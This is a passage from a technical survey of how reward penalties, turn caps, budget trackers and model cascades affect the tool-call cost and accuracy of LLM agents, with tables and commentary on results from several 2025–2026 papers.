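*AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a penalty that varies with difficulty, reports that OTC lowered a 1.5B model's accuracy by 14.2%. This relative figure matches the drop from 23.3% to 20.0% in the table, a difference of one AIME problem out of 30.

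Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, object to any reward that combines correctness with the number of tool calls. In a group with both right and wrong attempts, most of the variation in reward comes from correctness, so a small penalty on calls hardly affects the advantages. A large penalty discourages calls the model needs. Their method, HDPO, calculates a separate advantage for tool calls using only the correct attempts, as *Think Dense, Not Long* does for length. HDPO gives this advantage 0.15 times the weight of the advantage for correctness.

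Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and can call tools to crop or enlarge them. Tool use fell from 98% under plain GRPO to 2%. Accuracy on HRBench-8K, which tests small details in large images, rose from 79.2% to 82.0%, but was 80.5% with a weight of 0.20. So nearly all the calls were unnecessary on these questions, and an agent that makes almost no calls has not always failed. The results are weaker evidence for separating the two advantages, because the researchers did not run the same training with a combined reward.

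### A free allowance

The agent in Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026), *RETROAGENT*, pays nothing for its first 20 calls. It is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that plans how to make a target molecule from chemicals that are on sale. To do so it repeatedly queries a separate chemistry model, which suggests reactions that would produce a given molecule. If the agent makes $N$ such queries, the charge is

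$$\delta = \min\bigl(0.3,\; 0.02 \times \max(0,\, N - 20)\bigr)$$

A complete plan receives a reward of 1 minus a penalty based on the number of queries. The penalty is 0.1 for 25 queries and 0.3 for 35 or more. A second penalty of the same form applies to plans more than 20 reactions deep. A failed search receives a reward of −1 or less.

Because of the allowance, the agent gains nothing by skipping a query on an easy target. Because of the ceiling, even a plan that receives both penalties in full scores about 0.4, far more than a failure, so the agent has no reason to give up on a hard target. However, the query penalty stops growing after the 35th query, so it does nothing to shorten the longest runs. Zhu and colleagues limited those with a separate cap on turns.

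The agent solved 53.3% of 190 test targets on the first try. A version trained without the query penalty solved 50.8%, and one with both penalties doubled solved 48.3%. The gap between the first two is only about five targets, so it's unclear whether the query penalty improved the agent's planning. The drop with doubled penalties is larger and suggests the agent became too cautious.

An allowance of 20 suits a single kind of task. When questions need anywhere from zero to a dozen calls, using one allowance for all of them has the same problem as a fixed cap.

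### Which calls an agent could have skipped

Ye and colleagues set a different budget for each task. They first examined 221 GAIA runs by the 9B and 27B Qwen3.5 models. Another model judged each tool call and marked it as removable if the agent could have skipped it, or merged it with a neighbouring call, without losing evidence for the answer. It marked 68.0% of all calls as removable, and 82.8% of runs contained at least one. The larger model was only slightly better, with removable calls in 80.2% of its runs, compared with 85.7% for the smaller model.

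The 183 wasteful runs contained three kinds of waste. The table gives the share of these runs that contained each kind, and how often those runs ended in a wrong answer.

| Kind of waste | Share of wasteful runs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that return nothing new | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeats of an earlier call | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Useful clues left unused | 41.5% | 73.7% |

In one run, six searches returned a link to a World Bank table with the needed figures, but the agent never opened it. Only 5 of its 20 calls advanced the task, and it ran out of calls before answering.

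Like the overthinking measures for reasoning traces, the 68.0% relies on hindsight. A search that finds nothing looks removable afterwards, even if it was sensible to try. The error rates also do not show that repeating calls causes wrong answers, since an agent stuck on a hard question will probably both repeat calls and answer wrongly. The figure for repeats is more solid, because Ye and colleagues checked it against a simple text-matching rule. In a later set of 7,964 calls, the rule identified some as near-duplicates, and the judge marked 99.8% of these as removable.

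### A budget for each task

CARE-PO takes its training tasks from a public dataset that includes a successful run for each one. Before training, a judge model reduces that run to its essential steps. The number of steps becomes the task's reference budget $B$, and the facts that the agent has to look up become a checklist. A second prompt tests whether the budget is achievable. The budget then stays fixed, so it can't fall as the agent learns to make fewer calls, as OTC's record does. (*R^2* (2026) also fixes the charge in advance, by sorting image questions into categories before training. It reports 12% fewer calls than plain GRPO at similar accuracy.)

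The reward multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor:

$$R = \bigl[c + (1-c)\,b\,E\bigr]\cdot\bigl[1 + \lambda\tanh\bigl(\gamma(1-u)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $E$ is the share of the checklist that appears in the tool results. A wrong answer gets partial credit of at most $b$ before the efficiency factor applies. Since tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, the factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5 when $\lambda = 0.5$. If $b$ is below one third, no wrong answer can outscore a correct one.

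The cost $u$ counts how many budgets the attempt has spent:

$$u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{exact repeats}}{B} + (1 - E)$$

A repeated call therefore counts twice, and missing all the evidence carries the same penalty as spending the whole budget. The table shows rewards for correct answers when the budget is 3 and $\gamma$ is 1.

| Correct attempt | Cost $u$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 calls, all the evidence | 0.67 | 1.16 |
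| 3 calls, all the evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 calls, all the evidence | 1.33 | 0.84 |
| 3 calls, half the evidence | 1.50 | 0.77 |
| No calls, no evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Unlike under OTC, a lucky guess does not earn the highest reward, but it still earns more than a fully researched answer that took four calls. The agent has an incentive to research because guesses are usually wrong, and a wrong guess without evidence earns nothing.

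The last variable, $\gamma$, depends on a tag in the prompt. A "low" effort tag sets it to 1.5 and asks for fewer calls, while a "high" tag sets it to 1/1.5, allows extra calls and gives more partial credit. Both tags appear during training, so the user can choose between them afterwards, as with the effort settings described earlier. Near the budget, one more call lowers the efficiency factor by about $\lambda\gamma/B$:

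| Effort tag | Budget of 3 | Budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| None | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| High | 0.11 | 0.033 |

Suppose an agent with no tag has spent its budget, has all the evidence on the checklist and has a 60% chance of being right. Ignoring partial credit, a fourth call on the task with a budget of 3 is worthwhile only if it raises that chance to about 71%, while an eleventh call on the task with a budget of 10 only has to raise it to 63%. The second case is hypothetical, because all the training tasks had budgets of 3, 4 or 5.

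### What the budgets achieved

Ye and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 300 tasks. The table gives success rates and average calls on GAIA's 165 validation questions, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Before training | OTC | CARE-PO, low | CARE-PO, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5%, 8.27 | 28.1%, 4.14 | 31.9%, 5.01 | 31.9%, 7.60 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2%, 8.26 | 40.6%, 5.01 | 39.8%, 3.42 | 43.8%, 4.44 |
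| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3%, 10.66 | 52.1%, 5.57 | 57.4%, 5.20 | 54.7%, 6.12 |

At low effort, the 9B model made 59% fewer calls and processed 67% fewer tokens in total, with almost the same success rate. This required training. Adding the low tag to the untrained model's prompt removed only 1.25 calls and lowered its success rate by 3.2 points.

The high-effort setting raised the success rate only for the 9B model. At that setting, the 4B model made 50% more calls without succeeding more often, and the 27B model did slightly worse. It is unclear how much of the improvement over the untrained models comes from the penalty, because the comparison has no model trained on correctness alone.

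Runs that hit the limit of 20 calls accounted for 58.5% of the reduction in calls at 9B. Before training, 15.6% of runs hit the limit, and nearly all of them gave wrong answers. At low effort, 1.4% did. Averaged over all questions, calls in these runs fell from 3.11 to 0.28 per question. Many of the runs had been stuck repeating the same call. A lower cap could probably have saved some of these calls without any training, but it would also have stopped some long runs that were going to succeed.

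Giving up sooner does not explain all of the remaining saving. On the 37 questions that the 9B model answered correctly in every run before and after training, calls still fell by 57.5%. But the judge model classed 21% of the removed calls as necessary.

Those losses matter more on questions with little waste to remove. Ye and colleagues also tested the models on four sets of questions that mostly require combining two facts. The 27B model's success rate did not change significantly at either setting, and the 4B model's did not fall significantly. The 9B model did worse on all four sets at both settings. On 2Wiki, its success rate dropped from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and 70.4% at high. OTC at the same size scored 70.6% on 2Wiki and balanced success and calls better on all four sets, by Ye and colleagues' own combined measure.

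The comparison was reversed at 4B. On HotpotQA, OTC cut calls from 2.89 to 0.77 and lowered the success rate from 45.2% to 30.6%, while CARE-PO at low effort scored 44.8% with 1.25 calls. A fixed budget therefore doesn't reliably prevent a model from cutting too many calls. The 9B model made only 23% as many calls as before on these sets, compared with 48% for the 4B model, although the reward was the same.

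### Collapse to no tool calls

A penalty on calls can also teach an agent to stop using tools. In Ye and colleagues' 27B run with OTC, the average fell to 0.01 calls per attempt after step 300. The OTC results in the table come from an earlier checkpoint. A second run of 1,000 steps ended the same way, and success on the training tasks fell too.

The collapse is hard to reverse because once every attempt in a group makes no tool calls, the group contains no example in which a call helped. If the attempts are also all wrong, they provide no training signal for GRPO.

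CARE-PO adds the task's original successful run to each group of eight attempts, so the group always includes a successful example. Suppose all eight attempts make no tool calls and fail, while the original run used 10 calls against a budget of 4. The failed attempts get a reward of zero and the original run gets about 0.55. Under the standard GRPO formula, each failure then has an advantage of −0.35 and the original run has +2.83, so training moves the agent back towards using tools. When the agent's own attempts score higher than the original run, the trainer sets that run's advantage to zero so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid it.

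With this method, the 27B agent levelled off at about three calls and made none in fewer than 1% of attempts. It isn't clear which part of CARE-PO prevented the collapse. Ye and colleagues did not test the method without the added run. When they removed the penalty for missing evidence at 9B, the success rate barely changed (39.6% against 39.8%), while calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00. The evidence against OTC is also limited to one size, since the 4B and 9B runs did not collapse. The 27B runs used a higher learning rate, which may have contributed to the collapse.

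### Penalising calls mainly on easy questions

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When Not to Act* that ordinary training rarely shows whether a model could have managed without tools, because almost every attempt uses them. Their method, EAPO, therefore runs at least two of the 16 attempts in each group without tools, by forbidding them in the prompt and switching them off.

It then reduces the penalty on hard questions. If $d$ is the share of attempts that fail, $k$ the number of calls in an attempt and $k_{\min}$ the fewest calls in any correct attempt in the group, the trainer multiplies the attempt's reward by

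$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-(k - k_{\min})}$$

A correct attempt that makes one tool call more than the minimum loses 55% of its reward on a question that 14 of 16 attempts get right, but 8% on a question that only two get right. As in OTC, the minimum comes from the model's own attempts, so a lucky guess made without any calls can still set the minimum to zero. But the penalty stays small when successes are rare, and the minimum doesn't carry over to later rounds of training.

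The table compares EAPO with plain GRPO. The maths columns give accuracy averaged over five sets, and the search columns give F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, averaged over four sets. Each cell also gives the average number of tool calls.

| Model | Maths, GRPO | Maths, EAPO | Search, GRPO | Search, EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.7%, 1.13 | 55.0%, 0.97 | 36.3, 2.54 | 42.9, 2.01 |
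| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2%, 0.96 | 63.5%, 0.99 | 46.8, 2.87 | 51.6, 2.08 |

On search questions, EAPO made 21% to 28% fewer calls and answered more accurately. The penalty seems responsible for the reduction in calls, because removing it raised the 7B model's calls on HotpotQA from 1.99 to 3.49. The improvement in accuracy has other causes too, including a change to how strongly training reinforces tokens that the model was unsure about. Chen and colleagues did not compare EAPO with OTC.

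EAPO did not reduce the 7B model's tool calls on maths, even on problems it could usually solve without them. Before training, the model solved 90.2% of GSM8K's grade-school problems without tools. After EAPO it solved 92.0%, but still made 1.01 calls per problem. One possible reason is that the tool-free attempts came from a prompt that forbade tools, so the model may have learned to work without them when told to, but continued to call them when the prompt allowed it.

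## Limiting the number of turns an agent may take

Penalties on tool calls require training, which a company that rents a model usually can't do. But it can still stop the agent after a fixed number of turns. Many agent systems already have such a limit, mostly to prevent endless loops.

The same turn limit can affect models very differently. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) gave each model up to 30 turns per round to improve a program that competed against other models' programs in games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually used 23 turns, while GPT-5 and o3 used about 15. A cap of 20 would have interrupted mostly Claude, although the number of turns a model used did not correlate with how often it won.

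### Caps tight enough to save money

Gao and Peng (2026), in *More with Less*, tested tighter caps on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using ByteDance's open-source Trae Agent and three models from 2025. They first ran each model without a limit, then repeated the tasks with caps at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the number of turns that model had used. For Claude Sonnet 4, these caps were 44, 52 and 64 turns. After every tool result, the software showed the agent how many turns it had left. An agent that ran out of turns before finishing failed the task.

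The table gives the share of tasks solved and the total cost.

| Model | No cap | 75th percentile | 50th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75%, $585 | 71%, $447 | 63%, $384 | 60%, $313 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63%, $408 | 65%, $129 | 52%, $82 | 26%, $51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62%, $322 | 57%, $198 | 57%, $163 | 49%, $120 |

The loosest cap cut costs by 24% to 68%, while solve rates changed by between −5 and +2 points. Each setting was run only once, so the small differences in solve rate, including Gemini's gain, could be due to chance.

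The tasks lost to the cap were expensive. Under the 75th-percentile cap, Claude's solved tasks cost $6.30 each on average. Without the cap, Claude solved four more for an additional $138, or about $35 each, and GPT-4.1 solved five more at about $25 each. That is several times the average, but probably still less than it would cost to have a programmer fix the bug.

Gemini's cost fell by 68%, although its total number of turns fell by only 28%. Its longest runs had very long histories, and Google charged higher rates once a prompt passed 200,000 tokens. At the listed prices, that surcharge added about $65 to the uncapped bill and nothing to the capped one. Gao and Peng also turned prompt caching off, which makes late turns look more expensive than they are for most users. With caching, the savings would probably be closer to the fall in turns, which was 13% for Claude and 17% for GPT-4.1.

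The reported costs at the tightest cap may also be too low. An agent that produced no patch was supposed to get up to two more attempts. Gemini produced no patch on 63 tasks under the 19-turn cap, so three attempts at each would have taken 3,591 turns, yet the reported total for all 100 tasks is 1,749. Either the retries didn't happen or the total leaves them out.

Gao and Peng interpret Gemini's collapse at 19 turns as a weakness under extreme pressure. A simpler explanation is that Gemini's cap was harsher than the other models' caps. Its runs varied more in length, so its 25th percentile was only 48% of its average run, compared with 77% for Claude and 69% for GPT-4.1. When setting a cap by percentile, it helps to check the spread of run lengths as well.

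### Granting an extension

A second strategy starts with a lower cap and raises it only once, if the agent runs out of turns. The table compares this with allowing the full number of turns from the start.

| Model | 50th from the start | 25th, extended to 50th | 75th from the start | 50th, extended to 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63%, $384 | 64%, $324 | 71%, $447 | 70%, $387 |
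| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52%, $82 | 55%, $78 | 65%, $129 | 64%, $98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57%, $163 | 57%, $123 | 57%, $198 | 59%, $174 |

The extension saved a further 12% to 24% at the higher pair of limits and 6% to 24% at the lower pair. Solve rates stayed within three percentage points of those under the fixed caps.

Unused turns cost nothing, so an agent that finishes in 30 turns costs the same under a cap of 52 as under a cap of 64. The saving therefore has to come from a change in the agent's behaviour. The likely cause is the reminder, which shows a lower limit early in the run than the one eventually enforced. Gao and Peng instead attribute the saving to better allocation, on the grounds that a large fixed cap wastes turns on easy tasks.

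One of their examples fits this explanation. The task was to add the same small change to several classes in Django, a Python web framework. When Claude was told it had 64 turns, it spent more than 30 of them writing and debugging one large test script and ran out before producing a patch. When it was told it had 52, it edited the classes one at a time, finished as it reached the limit, and used a 12-turn extension for testing. Gao and Peng repeated the task ten times with each method, and Claude succeeded four times with the extended limit and twice with the fixed one, so the example could easily have had the opposite result.

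### A replication, and stopping on evidence instead

*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used the extension strategy as a baseline on all 500 tasks. It took the 25th and 50th percentiles from a separate set of software issues, which is more realistic than measuring them on the test tasks. Across two agents and two newer models, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, the strategy reduced cost by 41% on average and the solve rate by 10.7 points.

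Guo and colleagues' result mostly agrees with Gao and Peng's, although it sounds much worse. In Gao and Peng's experiment, the same schedule lowered Claude's solve rate by 11 points compared with no cap, Gemini's by eight and GPT-4.1's by five. Their more favourable figures come from comparing the schedule with a fixed cap that had already lowered the solve rate. Guo and colleagues did not test the looser schedule, from the 50th percentile to the 75th, which lowered the solve rate less.

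Their own method, EET, stops an agent when more work seems pointless. It first gives the agent a summary of a similar issue it has already solved. After each code edit or test run, the agent rates its confidence in the current patch from 0 to 100, and the software ends the run if the rating is above 90. EET also stops agents that write several candidate patches from producing more when confidence in the latest falls below 40.

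On the four combinations tested with both methods, EET cut cost by 26% on average and left the solve rate almost unchanged. The ratings helped predict success, as 64% to 93% of the patches rated above 90 passed the tests, compared with 9% to 14% of those rated below 40. Most of the calls saved within a patch came from issues that the agent failed to solve. For one agent using DeepSeek-V3.2, calls fell from 79.5 to 68.7 on unsolved issues and from 61.7 to 58.9 on solved ones. A turn cap, by contrast, stops hopeless and nearly finished runs at the same point.

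Without the summary of a past issue, Trae Agent with GPT-5-mini lost 10.4 points, about as much as it lost under the turn cap. EET also depends on a stock of solved issues, which a team starting on a new kind of work won't have, and it doesn't guarantee a maximum cost. It would work best with a loose cap.

### The cap and knowledge of the cap

A turn limit stops the agent after a set number of turns, and an agent that knows about the limit may plan differently from the start.

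Gao and Peng estimated the effect of a cap the agent isn't told about by counting how many unrestricted runs had solved the task within the limit. Under the tightest cap, Claude would have solved 24% of tasks without reminders, compared with 60% with them. GPT-4.1 would also have solved 24% without reminders, compared with 49% with them. The estimate seems fair even without a new experiment, because an agent that doesn't know about a limit has no reason to hurry. Reminders raised Gemini's result by only six points at its tightest cap of 19 turns and by 11 at its loosest, which suggests that 19 turns were too few for it to adapt.

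While building a benchmark for *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed agents 120 commands for each stage of a task and scored a stage as zero if the agent left no file. The agents tended to explore until they reached the limit and submit nothing. Ma and colleagues fixed this by showing the number of commands used after every result. They mention this only in passing and give no figures.

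The most direct test comes from Google. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave search agents a separate limit for each of two tools, one for web searches and one for opening pages. Their Budget Tracker adds a short block of text after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. It also starts the run with advice on how to behave when the budget is large or small. The total cost of a question is

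$$C = C_{\text{tokens}} + \sum_i c_i P_i$$

where $c_i$ is the number of calls to tool $i$ and $P_i$ is the price of one call. The token cost includes the discount for cached input.

The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

| Limit per tool | Tracker | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
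| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent matched the accuracy of the untracked agent with a limit of 100 and cost 31% less. The differences in accuracy are small, given that the untracked agent's score at a limit of 100 varied by about 1.2 points between runs.

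At the same limit of 10, the tracker raised the cost by 31%. The agent opened nearly twice as many pages, apparently because it could see that it had used little of that allowance. Knowing about a limit made this agent do more, but it made the coding agents do less. In both cases, the agent seems to have treated the announced number partly as a target, so a generous limit that the agent can see might increase the cost.

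The tracker also improved results when agents rarely reached the limit. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, it raised BrowseComp accuracy by one to two percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Without the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped after about 16 calls on average, because it judged that it had an answer or was stuck.

### Handing the task to another model

A run that reaches its limit doesn't have to end in failure. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, studied a system in which a small model tries each task first, and a large one starts again from scratch if the small one runs out of time or fails. If the small attempt costs $C_{\text{small}}$ on average, the large one costs $C_{\text{large}}$, and the small model solves a share $p$ of the tasks, the average cost is

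$$C_{\text{small}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{large}}$$

This is cheaper than always using the large model when $p$ is greater than $C_{\text{small}}/C_{\text{large}}$. For example, a small model that costs a quarter as much as the large one has to solve more than a quarter of the tasks. The real threshold is a little higher, because the tasks the small model solves are mostly easy ones that the large model would also have finished cheaply.

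The small model was GLM-4.7-Flash, with 30 billion parameters, and the large one was GLM-4.7, with 355 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the small model solved 62% of the easy tasks, 36% of the medium ones and 2% of the hard ones, compared with 77%, 68% and 36% for the large model. Zhou and colleagues calculated the combined system's results from recorded runs of each model on 466 tasks, without running the combined system itself. Total GPU time fell by 16.4%, from 2,585 hours to 2,160, and the solve rate rose from 71.2% to 73.4%.

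The solve rate could not have fallen in this calculation, because the system passed a task to the large model whenever the small model's patch failed the benchmark's own tests. It therefore solved every task that either model had solved. A company fixing a new bug doesn't have those tests. If its own checks miss a bad patch from the small model, the task never reaches the large model.

The time limit itself also saved little. The cheapest setting was 120 minutes, the maximum that any run could take. Shorter limits interrupted small-model runs that would have succeeded, and the extra work for the large model cost more than the interruptions saved. The saving therefore comes more from trying a cheap model first and checking its work than from limiting its time.

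Shortening the small model's limit from 120 minutes to 30 reduced the combined system's average time per task from 84.5 minutes to 65.5. The large model alone took 41.6 minutes. The extra time may be acceptable for work that an agent does overnight, but not for a programmer waiting at a screen.

Predicting each task's difficulty in advance would not have helped much. With perfect difficulty labels, sending the hard tasks straight to the large model saved 17.9%, only 1.5 percentage points more than the time limit did.

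### Caps while training an agent

A more basic reason to cap turns is that training needs a huge number of attempts. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter coding agent with plain GRPO as a baseline. The run used 16,928 attempts averaging 52 turns each, or about 880,000 turns in total. They capped each attempt at 60 turns. With a cap of 150, the total could have reached 2.5 million.

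The trainer then has to decide how to treat an attempt that the cap cut off. As in maths training, counting it as a failure discourages everything the attempt did, including any sensible searches by a search agent. Masking avoids this by leaving the attempt's own steps out of the update, although its reward can still affect the advantages of the other attempts in the group.

In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two choices. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions by searching the web and reading pages, with a cap of eight turns of tool calls. Between 10% and 15% of attempts hit the turn limit or a token limit before giving an answer. Zeng and colleagues included these attempts when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation, but left them out of the update.

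The table gives scores out of 100. The first column averages four sets of questions that require combining several facts, and WebWalkerQA questions require following links through a website. The agent gets four tries on GAIA.

| Training | Multi-step questions | GPQA | WebWalkerQA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 8, masking | 65.0 | 47.5 | 47.4 | 51.0 |
| Cap of 8, cut-off attempts fail | 63.1 | 45.7 | 43.2 | 49.7 |
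| Cap of 6, masking | 62.4 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 50.2 |

Masking was better on all four measures, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. Each row seems to come from a single training run, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence when taken individually.

This doesn't settle the question for anyone trying to save money, because Zeng and colleagues wanted their agent to search more. Its usual fault was answering too soon, and penalising attempts that ran out of turns would have pushed it towards stopping early. In the Skywork team's maths experiments, masking led more and more attempts to overrun. Zeng and colleagues don't report whether the same happened with their agent.

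Masking is also less suitable for runs that exceed the limit because they are stuck repeating themselves, since training ought to discourage that behaviour. Many of the overruns in CARE-PO's tests were of this kind. Giving partial credit for completed work, as FrogNano does, better separates these runs from those that were making progress, but it requires a way to check unfinished work.

### Limits that the agent cannot see

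A hidden turn limit can make the right action impossible to learn. Suppose an agent has a guess with a 20% chance of being right. One more search has a 50% chance of finding a page that would raise that chance to 90%, but the agent would need another turn after the search to submit its answer.

| Action | Two turns left | One turn left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search first | 55% | 0% | 27.5% |
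| Answer now | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Choose according to turns left | 55% | 20% | 37.5% |

If the agent can't tell whether it has one turn left or more, and both are equally likely, searching is the better choice. But whenever it has only one turn left, it will then submit nothing, much as Ma and colleagues' agents did. During training, the same search sometimes earns a good reward and sometimes earns nothing, depending on how many turns are left, which the agent's history doesn't show.

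Pardo and colleagues analysed this problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If the limit is part of the task, they recommend showing the agent how much time remains. If the limit exists only to make training more efficient, they recommend estimating the reward that would have followed the cutoff, rather than treating the cutoff as the end of the task.

GRPO can't follow the second piece of advice directly because it doesn't estimate future reward. Masking is the closest simple substitute, since it doesn't penalize an attempt that might have succeeded with more time. Counting the cut-off attempt as a failure makes more sense when the same limit will apply in use and the agent can see it.

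The problem is milder for language models than for many other learners. A model rereads its earlier turns, so it could in principle count them and learn roughly where a constant cap falls. It can't do this with a limit on time or money, because its history usually includes neither. It also can't learn a limit that varies between tasks by counting turns.

### Training under one cap and working under another

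Tang and colleagues capped the agent at 60 turns in training. In testing, they raised the cap to 150 and doubled the amount of text the agent could hold in its history. They wanted training attempts to use little compute, and they wanted the agent to have enough room in the tests to read, check and submit its work. Plain GRPO raised the success rate from 42.2% to 47.8% on SWE-bench Verified, from 19.3% to 24.7% on a version in several programming languages, and from 31.8% to 33.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. A short cap in training therefore doesn't prevent gains under a longer one. They didn't train with any other cap, so it isn't clear whether training with 150 turns would have produced larger gains.

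The short cap may have led the agent to test its work less often. The average number of test runs per attempt fell from 2.87 early in the first pass through the training tasks to 1.58 early in the second. When turns are scarce, each test run uses a turn that could have gone to the repair. But the reward also gives no direct credit for testing, which could produce the same decline without a cap, and Tang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

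Their full method adjusts the agent's software during training, and several of the changes address the turn limit. Early changes added reminders for the agent to save some turns for checking and submission. A later one made the tool that prepares a patch run the related tests automatically, so checking no longer needed a separate turn. The final version scored 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified, although these changes produced only part of the improvement.

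Raising the cap during training is a possible compromise. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen and colleagues (2025) gradually increased the step limit for web agents so that they could learn basic skills in short attempts before longer ones gave them room to explore and backtrack. The results support this schedule, but they come from web browsing, where exploring is a large part of the task. Longer attempts also cost more, and Tang and colleagues cite evidence that shorter ones can make reinforcement learning more stable.

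Scores fell when Zeng and colleagues lowered the cap from eight turns to six, which also suggests that a higher cap helps. However, they normally tested each model under the same cap used in training, so some of the drop may come from having fewer turns in the test rather than from what the model learned.

Raising a cap can only change an agent's behaviour if the agent comes near the cap. Liu and colleagues' untracked search agent made 15.1 calls with a limit of 30 per tool and 15.6 with a limit of 100. Training doesn't necessarily correct a tendency to stop early. Zeng and colleagues compared three models that started reinforcement learning from no worked examples, ordinary examples, or examples that followed random plans of three to eight tool calls. All three made more calls as training went on, but the third used tools more throughout and scored higher. For an agent that tends to stop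 early, the examples it starts from may matter more than a higher cap.
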